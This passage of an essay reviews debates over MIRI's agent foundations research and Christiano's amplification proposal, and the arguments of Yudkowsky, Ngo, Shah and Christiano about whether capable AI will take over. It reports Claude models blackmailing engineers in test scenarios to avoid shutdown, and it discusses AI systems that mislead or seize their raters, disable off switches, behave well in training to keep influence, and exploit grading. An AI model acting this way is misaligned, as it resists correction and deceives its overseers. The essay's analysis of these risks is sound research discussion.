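
He proposed capability amplification as a way to get beyond human ability. A person breaks a hard task into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI model, and combines the answers. The group is slower than a single copy but can do more. Developers then train a new model to do in milliseconds what took the group an hour, and use that model in the next round. He hoped this would produce a sequence of models, each much smarter than the last, that still reason in ways people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster.

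Christiano argued in 2017 that MIRI's approach, like capability amplification, had to break thinking into small steps. MIRI had to describe its steps explicitly enough for a computer to follow, such as making one logical deduction or adjusting the probability of one hypothesis. Amplification only needed steps that a person could carry out, which included all of MIRI's and more. A solution to agent foundations would therefore also solve capability amplification, but the reverse was not necessarily true. This made MIRI's problem harder, though he agreed that working out every step in advance would give more reason to trust the result.

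He also thought the two approaches shared a reliability problem. A neural network can do well in training and then fail badly on something new. Solomonoff's predictor and logical inductors can fail similarly, because they also rely on hypotheses nobody has inspected. He saw promise in examining those hypotheses, searching deliberately for inputs that make the system fail, and letting it act only when several independently trained versions agree, and he thought each remedy could work for either approach. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on the shared difficulties before turning to decision theory or logical uncertainty.

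Wei Dai doubted that solving agent foundations would also solve amplification. The solution might be to search exhaustively for the action that scores best on your utility function, which wouldn't help a person taking part in amplification, because people don't have a utility function to plug in. A theory of how an agent with well-defined values can keep them while rewriting itself has the same limitation. Dai's objection to the general claim is a good one, because whether agent foundations would solve amplification depends on the form of the solution. The work MIRI had described mostly assumed that the agent already had a goal.

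Dai also did not accept that the reliability problem was the same. He thought that if Solomonoff's predictor is unreliable, it is probably the wrong ideal, and researchers should look for a better one instead of adding safeguards to it.

He also objected that Christiano's systems would always have to keep up with rivals whose developers used whatever opaque and dangerous techniques worked best. He thought HRAD might avoid this race by drawing mainstream AI research towards designs that people understand. Christiano replied that he wanted his systems to be competitive but that his approach did not strictly require it, so a fair comparison would set both approaches the same goal. Another commenter thought that either approach could in principle pull the field towards safer designs, but that both were very unlikely to.

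Dai also thought it was too early to call Christiano's approach more promising, because it had received perhaps a tenth of the public criticism that MIRI's had. Christiano answered that his was easier to criticise, since he was already writing code for it. Dewey thought Dai's point had some merit but still found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid.

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he doubted that the eventual algorithm would look like anything he could then write down for amplification, his own proposal. He thought it was worth working on because powerful AI would probably involve learning, and because different kinds of AI share many alignment problems. If powerful AI did not involve learning, his work might turn out to be useless. Like MIRI, he was betting on the form that AI would take, and he bet on the methods people were already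 using.

### The forecasts in 2026

Christiano has been right about that part. In 2026, ten years into the twenty that Open Philanthropy's advisers were considering, the most capable AI systems are deep learning models. Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of his day, which now looks very unlikely for the first such systems. Someone redoing his estimate today would need a stronger reason to think that HRAD applies to neural networks.

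It is less clear whether learning from human judgement has worked as well as Dewey hoped. The closest current practice is training models on human preferences and written principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The paper concludes that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and had not taught the models how to behave when they were using tools and acting on their own.

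The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These matched the best results from the test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

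Training aimed at the test was less dependable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on such scenarios did not improve a model's results on separate automated audits, and warned that it could make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports progress on ten measurable kinds of failure but does not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

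Dewey had expected that if a lack of basic theory left people exposed to unforeseen problems, some would probably appear early, in systems too weak to do great harm, and that safety researchers would notice them. The blackmail is a good example. Researchers traced it to the training data and reduced it with better data, without a theory of ideal reasoning. Dewey also expected that some failures would not appear until a system was very capable, and success on these tests offers little reassurance about those.

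The results also do not test Dewey's proposal. His safety argument required people to endorse the steps by which a system reaches its decisions, but the reasons in Kutasov and colleagues' training examples are explanations the model gives to users. The researchers had switched off the model's extended private reasoning in those datasets, and Claude itself wrote and revised much of the material. Such training can make a model behave better without showing that it decides for the reasons it gives.

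Some of this training generalises poorly, which counts against Dewey's 75% but does little to support the 25%. Poor generalisation makes a better theory more desirable, but it is not evidence that agent foundations is the right theory for neural networks.

### MIRI's reassessment

Even if the theory did not fit machine learning, HRAD could be useful to someone trying to build advanced AI on different foundations. MIRI began research of this kind in 2017, most of it unpublished. Soares said he was most excited about the search for practical foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was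 going too slowly.

MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, and this was not a judgment on that work. In the same update, MIRI named two theoretical projects as its most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without taking the boundary between agent and environment for granted, and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. But the failure mattered for agent foundations because it removed MIRI's most direct way to make advanced AI fit its theories.

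In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. When the Agent Foundations team left that June, MIRI called the team's work "stellar" but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still called the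 team "a slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

MIRI's reasons overlap with the critics' on timing. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted that HRAD would help if deep learning led to transformative AI soon, and Shah had not expected the theory to be ready in time to affect real systems. But MIRI did not say its research had been aimed at the wrong problems. It thought most of the rest of the field was avoiding the core difficulties, and MIRI (2024) judged that alignment research everywhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Dewey and Christiano doubted HRAD partly because they saw a better alternative, which MIRI did not come to believe in even when it gave up on finishing the theory in time.

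Some people who shared MIRI's fears thought it was giving up on theory too soon. One commenter on the 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the alignment problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. Lisa Thiergart, who helped with the update, disagreed with it in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards and regulation.

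## Do ideas about goal-directed agents support confident predictions?

Agent foundations could be useful even if nobody builds an AI system from its theories. If people can use ideas about ideal agents to predict roughly how any very capable system will behave, they can identify a danger before a system exists that could demonstrate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used such ideas to argue that advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. Ngo, Shah and Christiano accepted more of these ideas than one might expect from their doubts about MIRI's research, but they did not think the ideas justified his confidence.

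His argument is about consequentialists, the kind of system MIRI expected the first really powerful AI to be. An expected utility maximiser is a consequentialist that gives each possible outcome o a number U(o), its utility, which measures how strongly the maximiser prefers that outcome. It then takes the action a with the highest Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action.

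The reason to expect capable agents to resemble this model is that agents who depart from it can lose things they value for nothing in return. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, one of a series of written conversations that MIRI hosted from late 2021, Soares gave the example of someone who acts as if two oranges are worth one apple and one apple is worth one orange. That person would trade two oranges for an apple, then trade the apple for one orange, and end up an orange short.

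None of this mentions neural networks or training. Yudkowsky goes further and concludes that training will produce systems that reason this way, with goals that are bad for people. According to Shah's summary of the argument in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), a system has to forecast consequences and search for ways round obstacles to produce plans that change the world. Developers select for systems that do impressive things, so they will eventually get systems that reason like this. But the selection doesn't determine which goals the plans serve, and most goals give a system reason to survive and gain power. Yudkowsky corrected Shah's draft and asked people not to call any of this his "main argument", because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions.

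### Have these ideas predicted anything?

Ngo worried that powerful abstractions apply less well in the real world. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about AI capability gains, he gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. Yudkowsky had emphasised this in his early writing, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. Yudkowsky answered that his argument was correct but about the wrong subject. Self-improvement would still matter once a system was smart enough, he said, but developers had found another way to make progress first. Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument as a forecast must also assume that nothing else will make it less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this. His forecast about consequentialists relies on the same assumption.

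Ngo then asked what successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Yudkowsky pointed to the Apollo programme, since humans had evolved to run around the savannah but had also gone to the moon. He thought a theory this basic would rarely surprise anyone, because people already know most of what follows from it. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everybody knew this beforehand, but he still considered it good evidence for the theory. Ngo agreed that old evidence counts, but said that people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits it. He considered new predictions almost the only reliable protection against this.

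In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a new regulation stops a person who wants money from making it. The theory predicts that this person will look for a way around the rule. Invented numbers can illustrate what this prediction depends on. Suppose a trader can earn 60 by complying, while a loophole pays 80 but carries a 10% chance that the regulator notices and the trader loses 50 instead. The loophole has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 50 = 67, so the trader uses it. If the trader also dislikes evading the spirit of the law as much as losing 10, the loophole is worth only 57, and the trader complies.

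The same theory gives both answers, depending on what we assume the trader wants. Yudkowsky's prediction is usually right about people because we know that most of them want money. To predict how an AI system will treat its operators' rules, we also have to know or guess its goals. Yudkowsky can reply that most goals would lead the system to evade the rules, but we would still need to know how likely training is to produce a goal that wouldn't.

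He later objected to Ngo's test itself. He argued that astronomers could use Newton's theory of gravity to find Neptune because it is a claim about the world, but that it makes little sense to demand a similar discovery from probability theory, which is a tool for valid reasoning. He thought Ngo should ask how anyone knows that a real system is close to the abstraction. Ngo said that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to apply. He compared it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, where a listener can't check Soros's claims about what the theory predicts. Ngo wanted new predictions because they would help him distinguish "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

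Yudkowsky was right that nobody should test the mathematics of expected utility like a theory of planets. But his own question still needs an answer for neural networks, and the mathematics doesn't provide one. He said that with only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, he had to reason as well as he could from existing observations, and he did not claim that his forecasts were as certain as thermodynamics.

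Ngo and Yudkowsky had difficulty finding a test on which they disagreed. They considered comparing the language model GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence who had spent a month with an economics textbook. Yudkowsky thought that fluent answers about economics would be little evidence of an ability to do science. He also did not trust peer review enough to count well-reviewed papers written by AI as evidence. Ngo asked what Yudkowsky had predicted between about 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky could not think of anything in particular.

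Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement about mathematics was closer to being testable. In their first discussion, Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky thought that the abilities needed to prove theorems and to act in the world overlap more than people expect, because humans prove theorems with reasoning that they also use to chip handaxes and deal with one another. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars, where a system that learns one has more or less learned the other. But he allowed that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorising a great many shallow patterns.

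Ngo wrote soon afterwards that he expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of research while still far from general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one designing nanomachinery. The first has now happened. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found a proof with the company's model, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language and a library for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Since both men had allowed for such a proof, it does little to settle their disagreement.

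The proof is some evidence against a guess Yudkowsky made when talking to Shah, that very large language models trained on online text would not learn to reason as well as a smart human engineer. But writing a proof is different from engineering, and Yudkowsky had hedged his guess. He said that fairly small changes to the models might be enough to get them to reason that well, and that these changes would bring back the dangers he associated with other kinds of AI.

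### Where would the wrong goal come from?

Shah agreed that consequentialist reasoning is dangerous and that people will build systems capable of it. He wanted to know why the reasoning would serve the wrong goal.

Shah and Yudkowsky discussed an example based on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games and plans its moves with a learned model. Suppose developers build a much larger version and train it on every video game, on predicting text and images, and on tasks with robots. Yudkowsky thought it could come to understand that some of its problems involve the people who write text, and start planning to influence them. He thought that if people got in its way, it would remove them for the same reason it had learned to stomp on the enemies in Super Mario Bros. Shah agreed, provided that the system had a misaligned goal. Yudkowsky said it would be very hard to guess in advance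 which goal the system would have and how training would produce it, just as it would have been hard to guess what humans would be like by knowing only that evolution selected them for reproductive success.

Shah felt that answers to his question often assumed what he was asking about, because they described what a capable system would do if its goal were bad. Yudkowsky later gave two answers that don't make this assumption. One is that training may produce a system whose goals just happened to score well in the training environment. Evolution similarly selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans build moon rockets without caring much about maximising their number of descendants. A trained system's abilities may likewise carry over to new situations much better than the match between its goals and the intended ones.

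Yudkowsky's other answer applies even if the system learns its objective perfectly. Suppose people rate its actions and it learns exactly what earns a high rating. People make systematic mistakes, so it will learn that some ways of misleading them also earn high ratings. Taking control of the ratings would earn it even higher ones. He concluded that a system aimed perfectly at this objective would be fatal.

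These arguments show how ordinary training could lead to a bad goal, but not how probable that is. Shah had this difficulty with the whole view. For each problem, he could agree that guaranteeing safety required solving it, but not that people were "near-certainly dead" if it went unsolved. Yudkowsky compared the situation to rocketry, where the forces are so large relative to the strength of the materials that most surprises are unpleasant.

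In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah explained why he was more optimistic. He argued that some safeguards raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, even though they don't solve it. For example, if a system only states plans and people carry them out, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough that those people don't realise where it leads. He also thought there was a real chance that a system's goals would turn out good enough without much alignment work, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

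Shah also doubted how well the expected utility maximiser model fits trained systems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he said that training gives a system a collection of heuristics that tend to earn reward, and that the result, like a human mind, does not separate neatly into a goal and an intelligence that serves it. This made him less confident in arguments that assume the separation, though he did not think it made AI safe.

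Shah and Yudkowsky agreed that nothing in expected utility theory prevents an AI from learning what people want and then pursuing it. Shah gave the example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent is uncertain about its human partner's goals and treats the human's behaviour as evidence about them. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows how to set up the agent to end up with the right goals. Once such an agent is confident about the human's goals, it also stops accepting correction, so any mistake in the setup becomes permanent.

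### Christiano's disagreements

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) responded to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons for expecting disaster. He assessed Yudkowsky's reasoning but hardly discussed agent foundations research, which he had covered much more in his 2017 comparison of MIRI's approach with his own.

He began with 19 points of agreement. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He agreed that training an AI to maximise reward does not generally make it want reward, and that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any motivation might behave well in training to preserve its influence. He also agreed that some of the most important questions would require people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because companies could build valuable products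 without solving alignment. Yudkowsky's abstractions suggest much of this.

Christiano objected to how much Yudkowsky concluded from ideas about goal-directed agents. He called Yudkowsky's reasoning about "the deep nature of consequentialism" too sloppy to reach correct conclusions, and the resulting claims "wildly overconfident". He thought many of Yudkowsky's points about how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations were roughly right but too imprecise to support several steps of inference. Shah had similarly argued that errors accumulate with each layer built on MIRI's theories.

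The post's one example from MIRI's own research is corrigibility. MIRI had looked for a utility function that would make an AI let people shut it down without trying to make them do so. A simple case shows why this is hard. If an agent assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 5 to being shut down, it has a reason to disable the off switch. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 15, it has a reason to get itself shut down. If they set both values to 10, it doesn't mind being shut down, but it has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares said that MIRI's attempts had other faults, such as producing agents that would bet at unreasonable odds that nobody would shut them down.

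Yudkowsky took these failures as evidence that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning it conflicts with the patterns of reasoning that make a system capable. Christiano did not think they were much evidence, because society had put very little effort into the problem and he doubted that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. The failures show that several natural ideas don't work for an exact expected utility maximiser, but they are weaker evidence about trained networks. Shah doubted that advanced AI had to be coherent enough for the conflict to matter.

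Christiano also questioned the prediction, closely related to MIRI's work on decision theory, that AI systems would cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. He expected early systems to be so messy that they would have to judge each other by their behaviour, much as humans do. He thought Yudkowsky often identified something important in the long run and then asserted, without evidence, that it would matter soon. One commenter thought that many of Yudkowsky's arguments assumed an AI that plans with exotic decision theory, and that the first superintelligent systems were unlikely to do this. If such agents turned out to be especially powerful, the commenter argued, people could later ask aligned AI research assistants for help with that problem.

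Shah agreed with almost all of the post, though he did not feel he knew Yudkowsky's thinking well enough to confirm what Christiano said about it. Ngo strongly supported many of its points. He argued that Yudkowsky would have found his ideas easier to explain if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence. But Ngo credited Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress. After their debate, he had moved about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the difficulty of coordination. Ngo recommended that people who found Yudkowsky's intuitions compelling develop them in detail, for example with toy models or by breaking down the concept of consequentialism. Agent foundations researchers could reasonably say that they were doing this.

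### Trial and error and the pace of progress

Christiano thought that Yudkowsky confused two claims. Christiano accepted that people must succeed on their first attempt at aligning an AI capable of taking over, but he rejected the claim that experiments with weaker systems can't teach them how. He thought researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures and could learn from them as researchers do in other fields. Nothing would force developers, however, to learn these lessons before going further, so he thought that needing to succeed on the first attempt made the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

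Shah had drawn the same distinction in his conversation with Yudkowsky, who replied that early failures do teach something. The researchers who hoped to make major progress on AI in one summer at Dartmouth in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it. Later experience supports both of them. Anthropic's researchers found out why their models resorted to blackmail and made this much rarer, but nobody knows whether such methods will work on a system capable of taking over.

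The longer people have systems similar to the dangerous ones, the more they can learn beforehand. Gradual progress was Shah's biggest reason for optimism when he spoke to AI Impacts in 2019. He guessed there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even if people concerned about the long-term future made no further effort. But if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more, a figure he held very loosely. Progress could be fast and still be gradual in his sense. A system twice as capable as a human might soon lead to one three times as capable, as long as nobody jumped straight to one 10,000 times as capable.

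Vanessa Kosoy argued in a critical review of Christiano's post that many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky stemmed from their different views on the pace of progress, and that fairly sudden progress was plausible. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve that obeys dx/dt = x² and speeds up smoothly until it becomes infinite at a definite date. Kosoy suggested that AI designed specifically to improve itself might follow a second hyperbola, which starts lower and rises faster.

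Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability from ordinary progress follows 1/(10 − t), where t is in years, and that capability from self-improving AI follows 0.1/(5 − t). The second curve starts at a fifth of the first one's level and overtakes it after about 4.4 years. Capability is continuous at that moment but starts growing ten times as fast. Someone who had watched only the first curve would expect capability to become infinite in about 5.6 more years, but it would do so in about 0.6. Progress can therefore be continuous and still leave very little time to experiment on systems like the dangerous ones.

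Kosoy also thought that people learn more from experiments when they have a theory to interpret them, and that deep learning lacked one. Like Yudkowsky, she argued that a rocket whose designers overlook something important is much more likely to explode than to become more efficient, so ignorance should make people more worried. She expected AI systems to understand one another's workings even if people did not. She sympathised with Christiano's complaint about overconfidence, though, and believed that her own research could solve problems that had defeated MIRI, although she was pessimistic about formalising corrigibility.

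Yudkowsky rejected her description of him as someone who thought people could solve the problem on paper. He expected neither paper solutions nor experiments on weak, safe systems to work. He wanted humanity to stop and find ways to increase human intelligence before trying again. His forecasts therefore support agent foundations less than one might expect, because he could be right about the danger even if the theory would not remove it.

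Christiano doubted Yudkowsky's arguments but was still not confident that things would go well. In November 2026, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'*. He worried that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit how they are graded. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about human ratings in his conversation with Shah, but Christiano was describing behavior that models were already learning.
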